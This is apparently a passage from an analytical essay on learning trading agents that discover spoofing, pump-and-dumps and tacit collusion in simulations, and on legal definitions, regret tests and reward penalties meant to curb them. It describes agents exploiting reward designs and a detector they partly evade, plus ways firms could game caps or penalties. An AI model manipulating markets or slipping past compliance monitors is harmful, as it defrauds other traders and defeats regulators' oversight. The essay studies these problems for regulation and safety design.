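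Each round had 21 steps, and the agent had to finish with no shares. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last. The researchers compared it with a conventional program that knew the correct equations for the market but had to estimate the numbers in them from simulated trades. The learning agent did better when random price movement was at a medium level, but the conventional program did better at a low level because it could estimate the numbers almost exactly.

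At the highest level of volatility, which the researchers based on Microsoft shares, the agent did not make a statistically significant profit. Neither did a program given the true equations and numbers. This is the most important limit that recent work has put on the earlier findings, but it does not show that manipulation is harmless at realistic volatility. The best strategy still had a positive expected profit, but 1,000 test runs were too few to distinguish it from luck. A firm that tested its own agent on a few hundred simulated days could miss a small manipulative profit for the same reason.

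The result at medium volatility also deserves somewhat less weight. The reward for each step rose with the amount the agent bought, which pushed the agent towards the first half of a pump-and-dump. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed this relationship, it learned to sell first. The rule that it must end with no shares then forced the second half of the trade.

### Collusion between learning agents

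The best-known study of collusion among trading agents is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023). In their simulations, several traders receive private information about an asset's value and use Q-learning, the method Byrd's agent used, to learn how aggressively to trade on it. Other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, which adds noise to the price.

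When informed traders all trade aggressively, the price quickly approaches the true value and little profit remains for any of them. Each earns more if they all hold back, because the price stays wrong for longer. The agents learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition, though they had no means of communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms behind this.

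When there is little noise, the agents punish each other for cheating. An unusual price shows that one of them has traded too aggressively, and the others respond by trading aggressively until cheating is no longer profitable. The two market makers that kept their spreads at four cents relied on the same threat.

When there is a lot of noise, the cause is a shared error in learning. Suppose trading hard earns $5 on average, but luck can add or subtract $50, while trading cautiously earns $2 on average with smaller swings. An agent that tries trading hard and loses $45 lowers its estimate of that action and may not try it again, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. It keeps trading cautiously instead. If every agent uses the same learning method, they all tend to make this mistake and end up trading cautiously. No agent is threatening another, so an investigator who searched the trading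 records for punishment would find none.

Cartea and colleagues found that agents can also coordinate their spoofing. They placed two market makers in one market, each using a policy it had worked out in a model that ignored the other. For Amazon and Cisco, their large orders cancelled each other out less than 5% of the time. More often, one maker tilted the order book and the other could also profit from it.

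The two market makers then continued learning together. In the Cisco market, with half-second steps and both makers starting with four units to sell, each had previously spoofed about nine times in 50 steps. After learning together, the first stopped spoofing and the second spoofed about 15 times. The first could now sell into an order book that its rival had tilted, and its own records would contain only well-timed offers.

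### What a duty on the training market could demand

The simplest restriction to write would forbid firms from training an agent against copies of itself. Copies that learn together have ample opportunity to develop a system of threats and responses that benefits them both. A supervisor could check training logs for such sessions, but the rule would also need to cover near-copies, such as the same program started from different random numbers.

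The ban would add little computing, but it would leave agents less prepared for the live market, where many agents with similar training may already trade. An agent that has never met one could react badly to it. The ban would also leave much of the problem unsolved. The market makers in Cartea and colleagues' first experiment spoofed even though they had not trained together. The ban also would not prevent the shared learning error if two firms bought the same software and trained it separately.

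There is better evidence that collusion itself depends on familiar opponents. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn took pricing agents that had learned to collude and paired them with agents from other training runs. Collusion consistently broke down, because the agents had adapted so closely to their original partners that their threats and concessions did not work on new ones. But when the researchers allowed only simpler strategies, collusion survived. These agents were sellers setting prices, not traders in an order book, and they did not keep learning with their new opponents. With those caveats, the result supports a ban on co-training, but it also suggests that restricting what agents can do may make their collusion more robust.

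A duty to train against varied opponents would follow from the same evidence. It would work less well against spoofing. In the earlier example, the spoofer made $16 when other traders believed its bids and would lose $8 if they ignored them. If a share p of the training markets contains believers, the average result is

16p − 8(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above one third. A firm could fill half its training markets with sceptics and the agent would still average $4 per spoof. If the agent could tell the markets apart, it would learn to spoof only where it worked. Variety also costs money, since ten sets of opponents may need up to ten times as much simulated trading, and someone has to design them. The rule would need a measure of how different the opponents must be, or a firm could change one setting and count the result as a new market.

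The strictest option would be to ban from training any artificial trader that reacts to the agent's resting orders. The agent could not then discover spoofing in training, but it would also fail to learn things that an honest trader needs to know. In a pure replay of recorded trading, an agent that must buy 4,000 shares might buy the same 400 at $10.02 ten times, because the recorded sellers do not react. Real sellers would raise their prices, and the agent's client would pay more for the shares.

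A narrower rule could let the artificial traders respond to completed trades but not to resting orders. The agent would then learn that heavy buying is expensive, while spoofing would still earn nothing. The rule would mainly burden market makers and investors with large orders, whose agents need to know how others respond to a big order in the book. It also wouldn't prevent agents from learning pump-and-dumps or benchmark manipulation, which both work through completed trades.

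For these reasons, a duty to identify the hazards may be more practical than a ban on any type of training market. The firm would record which traders in its simulator respond to the agent, what they respond to, and which positions count towards the reward. It would then calculate whether a false order, a round trip or a loss-making trade could increase the agent's reward. To screen for spoofing, the firm could use Cartea and colleagues' conditions, which require only fill rates that it can estimate from ordinary market data. But spoofing may still be profitable in a stock that fails the conditions, because they are sufficient but not necessary. The screen would also probably flag most of the market, since every stock Cartea and colleagues tested met the conditions, and so do little to help a supervisor decide which agents to worry about.

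### Whether toy markets prove anything

Trading firms can object that all these markets are unrealistically simple. The traders in them follow a few fixed rules and never become warier after being manipulated, and no exchange expels the agent. The 2026 result at Microsoft's level of volatility partly supports this objection.

Evidence from real markets points the other way. Cartea and colleagues cite research on the Korea Exchange that used records identifying individual traders and found that spoofing brought substantial extra profits. They also cite a survey by the Dutch financial regulator in which trading firms named the balance of bids and offers as a key input to their algorithms. So some real traders do respond to the order book, and people have made money by misleading them. Neither finding shows how often a learning agent would learn to spoof, and nobody has published a case of one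 doing so on a live exchange in the way these experiments describe.

The objection matters a great deal for forecasting how much manipulation learning agents will cause. It matters less for a duty on training, because the agent forms its policy in the simulator, however unrealistic that is. If the artificial traders are easy to fool, the agent will learn to post false bids and bring that habit to the live market. Real traders may be harder to fool, in which case the habit will lose money, but the false bids will still reach the exchange.

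## Defining the prohibited conduct precisely enough to program

Legislators wrote the current definitions of market manipulation for courts, and engineers cannot turn them directly into code. American law depends on what the trader intended, and European law mostly on the signal an order gives to others. Neither sets a numerical limit. American law does not prohibit tacit collusion, so a rule against it would need a new definition.

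### Intent in American law

Section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing in futures and swaps, which it describes as placing a bid or an offer that the trader already intends to cancel before anyone can fill it. In its guidance, the CFTC (2013) requires some degree of intent beyond recklessness. Intent to cancel is enough, because the CFTC declined to also require intent to manipulate the market. A single order can violate the section. A trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to trade does not violate it.

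Trading firms had asked for exemptions that a programmer could code in a line or two. One would have covered any order that others had a chance to fill, however briefly, and another would have covered partially filled orders. The CFTC adopted neither and said it would consider the market context, the person's pattern of trading, how the orders filled and any other relevant facts. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, had objected that many legitimate practices are "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned conduct unless the law also requires manipulative intent.

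Shares fall under securities law. There, as Rauterberg explains, both regulators and private plaintiffs must prove intent as well as a manipulative act.

### Misleading signals in European law

Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (2024 consolidated text) treats an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. This test does not mention intent. The article expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies. A trader has a defence only if she establishes that she had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that a national authority has accepted. Article 15 also bans attempted manipulation.

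Courts can apply such words strictly. According to *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT*, France's highest administrative court confirmed in 2021, in a case against the trading company Vitol, that conduct likely to give a false signal is enough to breach the EU's similar law for energy markets.

A test based on signals still requires the program to determine whether the sender wanted the shares. It looks easier to program than a test based on intent because a simulator can measure how other traders respond to an order, but a large honest order also moves prices. Other traders take a bid for 5,000 shares to mean that somebody will buy 5,000 shares at that price. That signal is true if the sender would be content to buy them and false otherwise.

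An annex to the same European Union law, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), lists indicators of manipulation. The first, in the British version that Better Regulation reproduces, is the extent to which a person's orders or trades make up a significant proportion of the day's volume. A program can compute the proportion, but the annex sets no threshold for what is significant. It also states that the list is incomplete and that an indicator is not necessarily manipulation in itself.

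### What a learned policy could intend

Hall (2026), in *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, observes that lawmakers defined scienter, a culpable state of mind, with human defendants in mind. For a learning agent, a court can examine at least three things instead of a state of mind.

One approach is to look at the deployer's state of mind. A firm that watches its agent post and cancel false bids, understands what they do and leaves it running looks much like a human spoofer. But a firm that never checks may be only reckless, which is not enough for spoofing under the CFTC's guidance, so this approach rewards firms for not checking. Engineers also can't program the test into an agent, because the answer depends on what people at the firm knew.

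A court could also look for intent to spoof in the reward function. It would find none in Byrd's experiment, where the reward contained nothing that favoured cancelling orders. If the court instead held that the firm intended whatever the reward made profitable, it would also condemn agents that quote fairly, since they may have exactly the same reward.

The third is a counterfactual test, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of intent. An engineer would check whether the agent would still place the order if other traders did not react to it. The simulated traders must still be able to fill the order, but they stop using the order book to predict prices. In the first spoofing example, the false bids turned an $8 loss into a $16 profit. Without the reactions, they would only add message charges and the risk of an unwanted purchase. An honest bid would still be worth placing, because somebody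 may sell to the bidder.

The test needs careful wording. A trained policy will keep posting false bids for a while after other traders stop reacting to them, because nothing it observes reveals the change. The engineer must therefore measure whether the order is still profitable, or retrain a copy of the agent in the unresponsive market and see whether the copy posts it. The test can also wrongly flag honest traders. For example, an investor who displays a large bid to attract sellers is relying on their reactions, but she wants the order to fill.

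Congress could remove the need to prove intent, but engineers would still need to know what conduct to prevent. Rauterberg describes a bill that would make this change, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would make people who deploy an AI liable for its breaches of securities law unless they took reasonable steps to prevent them.

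### Two identical sequences

Suppose a trader holds 400 shares, and other traders' orders in the book add up to bids for 1,500 shares and offers of 600. The trader then sends these orders:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 seconds | The trader offers 400 shares at $10.02 |
| 0.1 seconds | The trader bids for 2,000 shares at $9.99 |
| 0.9 seconds | Somebody buys the 400 shares at $10.02 |
| 1.0 seconds | The trader cancels the bid for 2,000 |

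In one version, the trader is a market maker that wants to sell its 400 shares and would gladly buy 2,000 more at $9.99. When someone takes its offer, it suspects the price is about to rise, so it cancels its bid and works out new quotes. In the other version, the trader only wants to sell. It posts the bid to make other people expect a price rise, and cancels it once the shares are sold. A judge who knew both motives would call only the second bid a spoof, although in both versions the buyer bought because they saw the large bid.

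**The cancellation ratio** divides the shares a trader cancels by the shares it posts. Here it is 2,000 ÷ 2,400, or 83%, for both traders. A cap of 60% would stop the market maker and many other traders who must constantly update their orders. The spoofer could get under the cap by trading another 1,000 shares honestly, which would lower its ratio to 2,000 ÷ 3,400, or 59%.

**Size imbalance before an opposite trade** compares a resting order with the trade that follows on the other side. Both traders bid for 2,000 shares and sold 400, a ratio of five. A limit of three would catch the spoof, but also any market maker that wants more stock than it has to sell. It would miss small spoofs in thin order books. In Cartea and colleagues' data, a bid for about 125 shares was enough to tilt Microsoft's order book. An agent that placed such a bid and then sold 100 shares would have a ratio of only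 1.25. The limit would also miss an agent that posts false bids for a share and sells a futures contract linked to it, unless the program combines the two markets.

**Profit due to one's own price impact** is the trader's actual profit minus what it would have earned if its orders had not moved other people's prices. Without the large bid, the trader would have had to sell at the best bid of $10.00, so the bid was worth 400 × $0.02, or $8. This is the best of the three measures in principle, because large honest orders usually move the price against the sender. The measure would also catch the benchmark manipulator who lost $30 on shares to gain $200 elsewhere, if the program counts all the agent's contracts.

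But the honest market maker also gains $8, because the buyer reacted to its bid in the same way. The measure also gives a score of zero to a spoof that fools nobody, although American law bans the intent and European law bans the attempt. Finally, the price without the order has to be estimated. If chance alone typically moves the price by ten cents while a trade is open, a two-cent effect is two standard errors from zero only after about 100 repetitions.

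No formula could separate the two traders on this evidence, because a program given identical inputs must return identical scores. A longer record would help, because over a month the market maker would sometimes buy shares and keep them, while the spoofer would tend to cancel whenever its order looked likely to be filled. It therefore makes sense for the CFTC to look at patterns and fills, but a reward or a filter often has to judge an order within milliseconds.

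The firm can also test the policy directly, which it could not do with a human trader. It can place the agent in a simulated situation where the bid for 2,000 shares has just filled, and check whether the agent's expected reward rises or falls. It should rise for the market maker and fall for the spoofer. However, a spoofer that nearly always cancels in time has rarely had a bid filled, so its own estimate of a filled bid's value may be poor. The engineer would do better to let the simulation continue and record what the agent earns.

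### Collusion without an agreement

Under current understandings of American antitrust law, liability for price fixing requires an express agreement, meaning some overt communication, as Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. The Supreme Court described tacit collusion in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". A program could search firms' messages to each other for an agreement, but the market makers that kept their spreads at four cents sent no messages, so it would clear them however wide their spreads were.

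Judges have a practical reason for this position. In 1988 Judge Stephen Breyer wrote that it was close to impossible to devise an enforceable remedy, because a court would have to order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely responses when setting prices.

Hartline and colleagues propose a definition that does not depend on an agreement. A seller is not colluding if its prices are approximately the best response to the market it faces. To measure the gap, they use regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

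R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the seller's price in round t, c is its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p. The rule σ (sigma) replaces each price with another, such as "charge three wherever I charged four". The seller meets the definition if R approaches zero as T grows.

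Each market maker in the earlier example would have made $2,000 a day instead of $1,500 if it had quoted three cents wherever it quoted four. Its regret is therefore $500 a day and never shrinks. When both firms quote two cents, regret is zero, because a wider spread would lose all the business and a narrower one would earn nothing.

The calculation holds the rival's spread at four cents, so it excludes the price war that would follow a cut. A firm that keeps its spread wide for fear of retaliation therefore fails the test. Requiring firms to pass it comes close to the order that Breyer thought no court could give. Hartline and colleagues argue that algorithms can comply, because known ones achieve vanishing regret whatever their competitors do.

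The definition does not depend on how the collusion arose. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the definition identifies both algorithms that learn retaliatory strategies and algorithms that make statistical mistakes. These resemble the two mechanisms that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found among trading agents. According to work described in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), the market outcome is fully competitive if every seller meets the standard.

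A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with the profit from its best single price. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can pass it. In their example, two sellers who would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in competition agree to charge 0.66. One of them can recognise buyers who would never pay that much, and offers them 0.30. This seller passes the simpler test because no single price would earn it more than this mixture, but it fails the full test because it would earn more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

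### Missing prices and hidden costs

Computing regret requires knowing how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The 2024 method required a seller to use every possible price some of the time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and instead uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the records.

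A market maker would no longer have to quote unprofitable spreads to produce data, since even a large volume at those spreads would not have earned it more. But suppose an honest market maker has only quoted two-cent spreads. Its records cannot rule out that it would have kept its 50,000 pairs at four cents and made $1,500 instead of $500, so its pessimistic regret is at least $1,000 a day. To clear itself, it would have to quote wider spreads occasionally and lose business. Hartline and colleagues accept this burden because they think the seller is responsible for showing that it is competitive.

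The definition applies to a single run of an algorithm. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes even if the auditor knows about the coin. The definition therefore suits outcome liability better than a design duty. A design duty could require an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of vanishing regret, with regret audits of the live record as a separate check.

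The test is weaker when the auditor doesn't know the seller's exact cost. If the auditor knows only a range, the seller passes as long as any cost in that range would make its regret low. Suppose a market maker's true cost is one cent, but the auditor's range includes two. If its cost were two cents, it would appear to earn $1,000 at a spread of either four cents or three, so charging four would show no regret. Hartline and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with Q-learning sellers, and conclude that a regulator may have to investigate what costs are reasonable. This would be difficult in financial markets because the definition assumes a fixed cost, while a market maker's largest cost is often what it loses to better-informed traders, which changes from hour to hour.

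Some recent laws and bills on pricing software try to stop algorithms from exchanging information or require them to act independently. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that a strict version of this idea conflicts with the regret standard. Even when each agent sees only its own results, the agents' choices can become correlated, and an agent that uses everything its own history reveals will profit from the correlation. For a broad class of algorithms that adjust gradually, there are games in which learning to zero regret cannot avoid producing this exploitable correlation. The proof constructs particular games, and in some pricing games learning is known to settle without producing it. The result is a good reason not to define collusion as any correlation between agents,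 but it does not justify firms deliberately sharing confidential data.

### Whether the law should stay vague

The vagueness of spoofing law may be an advantage, because a published limit shows traders how far they can go. If the CFTC had exempted every order that other traders could fill, the spoofer in the example would have been exempt, since its bid was open to sellers for nine tenths of a second. An exemption for partially filled orders would have been almost as easy to exploit, because the spoofer could have let 100 shares fill and cancelled the rest.

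This argument is stronger for learning agents. A human trader who knows of an 80% cap on cancellations might stay at 70% to be safe. An agent that loses reward only above 80% will move up to the limit if more cancellations earn more money.

An engineer cannot write a penalty for "misleading" conduct into an agent's reward without a way to measure it. If the standard is vague, each firm chooses its own measure, and the firm with the loosest one may earn the most. A supervisor who thought a firm's measure too weak would have no agreed figure to compare it with.

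A legislature could use a different form for each purpose, keeping the broad ban on spoofing and publishing a minimum set of calculations for the design duty. It would warn that an agent can pass these calculations and still break the law. The European list of indicators already works roughly this way, but it contains no numbers. An agent would still trade up to the published limits, but its firm would remain liable for any spoofing the calculations missed.

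Publishing a regret limit would do less harm. A market maker gains little by approaching the limit, because to stay within it the firm must still quote nearly the most profitable spread available against its rivals' actual quotes. It would gain more by exaggerating its costs. In the example, if both firms convinced the supervisor that a pair of trades cost two cents instead of one, each could keep the four-cent spread and make $1,000 a day more than under competition.

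## Writing the prohibition into the reward

A firm that can score an agent's orders for misconduct can use the score in training, either by subtracting it from the agent's reward or by setting a limit on it and letting the agent earn as much as possible within that limit. Engineers use both methods widely. Neither amounts to a ban unless the firm chooses the size of the penalty or the limit well, and both depend on how accurately the score measures misconduct.

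### A penalty and a limit

With a reward penalty, the training software subtracts an amount from the reward whenever a detector scores a prohibited pattern. The agent then learns to maximise

expected profit − λ × expected violation score

where λ (lambda) is a price per unit of violation that the firm fixes before training. The alternative is a constrained problem:

maximise expected profit, subject to expected violation score ≤ d

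Here the firm fixes the limit d and sets no price. A formula called the Lagrangian links the two:

L = expected profit − λ × (expected violation score − d)

The software now adjusts λ itself. After each batch of practice trading, it calculates

new λ = old λ + η × (measured score − d)

and replaces any negative result with zero. The step size η (eta) controls how fast λ moves. As *CSPO* (2026) explains, λ keeps growing while the agent exceeds the limit, so violations cost more in the next batch. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case where η is zero and λ never changes.

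A fixed λ can be too low to deter spoofing. In the first spoofing example, the spoofer made $16, and would have lost $8 if it had sold right after buying. Suppose a detector scores the spoof at 0.8 and an honest sale at zero. If λ is $10, the penalty is $8 and the spoof still earns $8 after the penalty, so the agent keeps spoofing.

If λ is $25, the penalty is $20 and the whole manoeuvre loses $4, so the agent would not buy shares in order to spoof. But if it already holds the 400 shares, it would still spoof, because spoofing before it sells loses $4 and selling honestly loses $8. Only a λ above $30 prevents this. With 4,000 shares and the same price movement, λ would have to exceed $300. A supervisor who finds "λ = 50" in a firm's code therefore cannot tell whether the penalty would prevent spoofing or only reduce the gain from it without knowing how large that gain could be.

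A limit is easier to check than a penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit is a claim about the model that is either true or false, whereas a firm can lower a coefficient and call it routine tuning. Finding the right coefficient is also slow. In one of their examples, on the size of a neural network, it took seven full training runs.

Sometimes no penalty coefficient will lead an agent to the best permitted policy. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, which earn $0, $30 and $100 and commit zero, four and ten violations. If the limit is five violations, the $30 policy is the best one permitted. A penalty below $10 per violation gives the $100 policy the highest reward, and a penalty above $10 gives it to the $0 policy. This would matter for a rule that permits some of a behaviour, such as a limit on the number of messages. It matters less for spoofing,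 where the limit is zero and a large enough penalty would eliminate violations if the detector were perfect.

### What a limit on the average permits

The constraint applies to an expected score, which is an average, so it can allow some spoofing, while the law allows none. A limit of one spoof a day would allow about 250 a year, which would earn $6,000 more than honest sales at an advantage of $24 each. The agent could also avoid spoofing for nine days and then spoof ten times on the tenth, when other traders are easiest to mislead.

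Setting d to zero would remove the allowance in principle, because a score that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But a real detector sometimes gives honest trading a small positive score, so an active agent could rarely meet a limit of zero. The firm would have to set a small positive limit instead, which would bring back the allowance.

Some guarantees for these methods are weaker still. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes a soft total of violations, in which days under the limit offset days over it, from a hard total, which counts only the excesses. Under a limit of one spoof a day, an agent that alternates between none and two has a soft total of zero, while its hard total grows by one every two days. The paper's guarantees cover cumulative violations and do not imply that any particular episode is safe during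 learning. That is acceptable in a simulator, where spoofs harm nobody, but not if the agent learns in a live market.

Adjusting λ automatically also causes practical problems. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), one leading method has difficulty when the measured violations are noisy, as a detector's scores would be, and another makes λ oscillate. Engineers can dampen the oscillation with techniques from control theory. In *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025), an options market maker chooses part of its own λ in each situation. An agent that maximised only its next reward would set that part to zero, but the paper argues that later rewards keep it positive when violations are likely. The violations in that paper are inconsistent option prices, not offences, but a supervisor would have good reason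 to object to an agent that helps set the penalty for its own offences.

### Results on portfolios and market making

*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of these methods in trading. The researchers trained agents to divide money among ten exchange-traded funds under six rules that changed with the state of the market. For example, the agent had to keep at least 40% in shares in a rising market and at most 30% in a crisis. They trained the agents on data up to 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to May 2026, which included 97 crisis days.

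| Method | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Separate safety term | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% |
| Fixed program that follows the rules | 0% | 0% | 58.1% |

The penalised agent broke the rules on a third of days because shares did well in the test period and the extra return often covered the penalty. Yıldız and colleagues describe this as an exchange rate between violations and returns. Their own method leaves the reward unchanged and adds a separate term to the training objective, based on the estimated probability that the agent's chosen allocation obeys every rule.

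This reduced violations much further, but the objective is still a weighted sum of profit and compliance, and no weight tested brought the rate below about 5%. The average also obscures the higher rate in crises, when breaches occurred on one day in four. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the table gives results for only one penalty weight and a heavier one might have done better.

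The fixed program never broke a rule and earned about as much as the penalised agent. Portfolio rules are arithmetic on the agent's own holdings, so a program can check them exactly before each trade, and a firm has no reason to rely on a penalty to enforce them. Firms might still need a learned score for spoofing, because it depends on a sequence of orders and the reason for them.

Two other papers give reasons to doubt fixed penalties. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a penalty on a market maker's inventory. In one simulated market, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of the agent's cash flow from 8.20 to 2.81 when the agent could hold two lots, but only from 2.39 to 1.41 when it could hold twenty. The effect also varied between markets, so a coefficient that a supervisor approved for one share might do little for another. *Law-Strength Frontiers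 and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalised an agent for breaking mathematical "laws" of option pricing. Learning agents did not outperform simpler strategies on both profit and violations, whether they were trained with the penalty or selected after training by their violation scores.

### A penalty that the agent gets back

Suppose a rule requires the reward to contain a negative term whenever the agent holds shares and has a large, suspicious bid in the book. A firm could comply without discouraging any spoofing.

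The method is called potential-based reward shaping, and engineers normally use it to speed up learning. They assign each situation a number Φ (phi), its potential, and add to the reward at each step

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be −$100 while the suspicious bid rests in the book and zero otherwise, and let γ be 0.99. A spoof that lasts three steps then changes the reward as follows:

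| Step | Added to the reward | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts the bid | −$99 | −$99.00 |
| The bid rests | +$1 | +$0.99 |
| The agent sells its shares and cancels the bid | +$100 | +$98.01 |
| Total | | $0.00 |

The agent pays $99 when it posts the bid and gets everything back when it cancels. The same happens with any potential and any sequence of actions, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. After T steps, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, only two terms remain:

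total added = γᵀ × Φ(final situation) − Φ(first situation)

The agent's policy cannot affect the first situation. The other term is zero if the final situation has zero potential, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says is necessary for the guarantee. The term also approaches zero if trading continues indefinitely, γ is below one and the potential is bounded. In either case, the shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total, so the best policy stays the same.

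Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, along with a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, no other change based on transitions between situations, apart from rescaling the reward, is sure to preserve the best policy in every environment.

The theorem covers only the best policy. Shaping changes how fast the agent learns, so an agent that stopped training before reaching that policy might spoof less, but a rule-maker should not rely on that. A better rule would apply to the total penalty. The firm could simulate a spoof and an honest sale from the same starting position, add up the discounted penalties in each, and show that the spoof's total penalty exceeds any profit it could gain.

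### Byrd's detector and the agents it guided

Byrd used a penalty that the agent does not get back. To build the detector, he recorded every order and cancellation in a simulated market that included his programmed spoofer, then split each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. This gave 2,611,707 sequences, of which 84,666 (about 3.2%) came from the spoofer. He labelled all of the spoofer's sequences as spoofing, including any that contained no spoofing.

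He compared six neural network designs and chose one whose only inputs are whether each action is an order or a cancellation and whether it is on the buy or sell side. Adding price and size did not improve the results on his data. The detector therefore gives the same score to a sequence of bids for 5,000 shares and an otherwise identical sequence for 100. This would be a serious weakness on a real exchange, where many honest traders post and cancel small bids.

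Byrd then guided two agents with the detector. Both had the unconstrained agent's full set of actions. One had a shaped reward. Whenever it closed a position at a profit r, it received

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where Θ (theta) is the detector's score for its last 20 actions. At a score of 0.8, the $16 from the spoof becomes $3.20. This is still more than zero, so unless the score is exactly 1, a profitable spoof remains better than doing nothing, apart from message charges. The agent gives it up only if it finds something with a lower score that pays more.

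The other agent kept its ordinary reward, but the detector changed how it chose actions. Without guidance, it would pick each action with a probability that rises with the action's estimated value Q. Byrd's reranking reduces the influence of Q for suspicious actions:

P(a) = exp[Q(a) × (1 − Θ(a))] ÷ Σⱼ exp[Q(j) × (1 − Θ(j))]

Here Θ(a) is the score that the agent's recent history would receive if it took action a, and the sum covers all available actions j. Suppose reposting a large bid has a Q of 4, selling 2 and waiting 1. Without the detector, the agent reposts 84% of the time. If the detector scores reposting at 0.9 and the other actions at zero, the probability of reposting falls to 13% and that of selling rises to 64%.

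The formula can make a suspicious action more likely when every option looks bad. If all three actions had a Q of −2, the suspicious one would become about six times as likely as each of the others, because multiplying −2 by 0.1 brings it closer to zero. A firm that copied the formula would have to scale its rewards to keep the Q estimates positive. It would also have to keep the detector running in the live market, because reranking does not penalise the profits from which the agent learns its values.

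The results were as follows. Profits are daily averages, and the last column adds together the ten fast traders.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Fast traders' combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy written by hand | 0.000 | $517 | $13,000 |
| Spoofing policy written by hand | 0.842 | $48,627 | $1,445,000 |
| Restricted: can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |
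| Unconstrained | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7,024,000 |
| Reranked actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |
| Shaped reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |

### Whether the guided agents stopped spoofing

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made respectable profits without learning to spoof. Compared with the unconstrained agent, reranking reduced the detector score by 94% and the fast traders' losses by 89%. Both kinds of guidance eliminated the unconstrained agent's rare but very large losses.

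The guided agents look much worse than the restricted agent. They earned about 50 times as much, and the fast traders lost about 55 times as much. Some of the extra profit could be legitimate, because the guided agents could wait for a better price by posting a bid. But buying at slightly lower prices would hardly cost the fast traders about $750,000 a day. More likely, the guided agents' bids still misled the fast traders, in sequences that the detector scored low or in occasional full spoofs.

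Byrd acknowledges that his conclusion assumes spoofing is the same thing as a high detector score. The counterfactual test of intent could check this assumption. If the finished agents' profits fell to around $400 once the fast traders no longer read the order book, the agents had still been profiting from misleading bids.

The comparison with the unconstrained agent also depends on the size of that agent's bids. Its average profit of $61,764 is for bids of 2,500 shares, while its score of 0.755 is an average over all six sizes that Byrd tested. Its profit varied about fivefold across those sizes, so the reranked agent earned between 18% and 92% as much, depending on which profit figure one uses. The experiment therefore does not reliably estimate how much profit a firm would lose by adopting the detector.

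The table also suggests that a penalty based on the agent's own gain, even one that takes all of it, could be far smaller than the loss the agent caused the traders it misled. The reranked agent earned less than 3% of what the fast traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, whom the fast traders had presumably been exploiting before.

### False alarms when spoofing is rare

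On the fifth of the data that Byrd set aside for testing, his chosen detector missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms. The test set held about 505,000 lawful sequences, so the false alarm rate was

36 ÷ 505,000 ≈ 0.007%

or about seven in every 100,000. In the test set, where 3.2% of sequences were spoofs, 99.8% of alarms were correct. But the proportion depends heavily on how common spoofing is:

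| Spoofs per 100,000 sequences | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,242 (as in the test set) | 3,242 | 7 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 93% |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12% |

If one sequence in 100,000 is a spoof, about one alarm in eight flags a real spoof. Nobody knows how often learning agents spoof, but it should be rare if the penalty works.

False alarms this rare would do little harm in training, because an agent that trades lawfully would lose some reward about once in 14,000 sequences. They would matter more if the firm or a supervisor treated each alarm as a suspected offence, because investigators would then spend most of their time on lawful trading.

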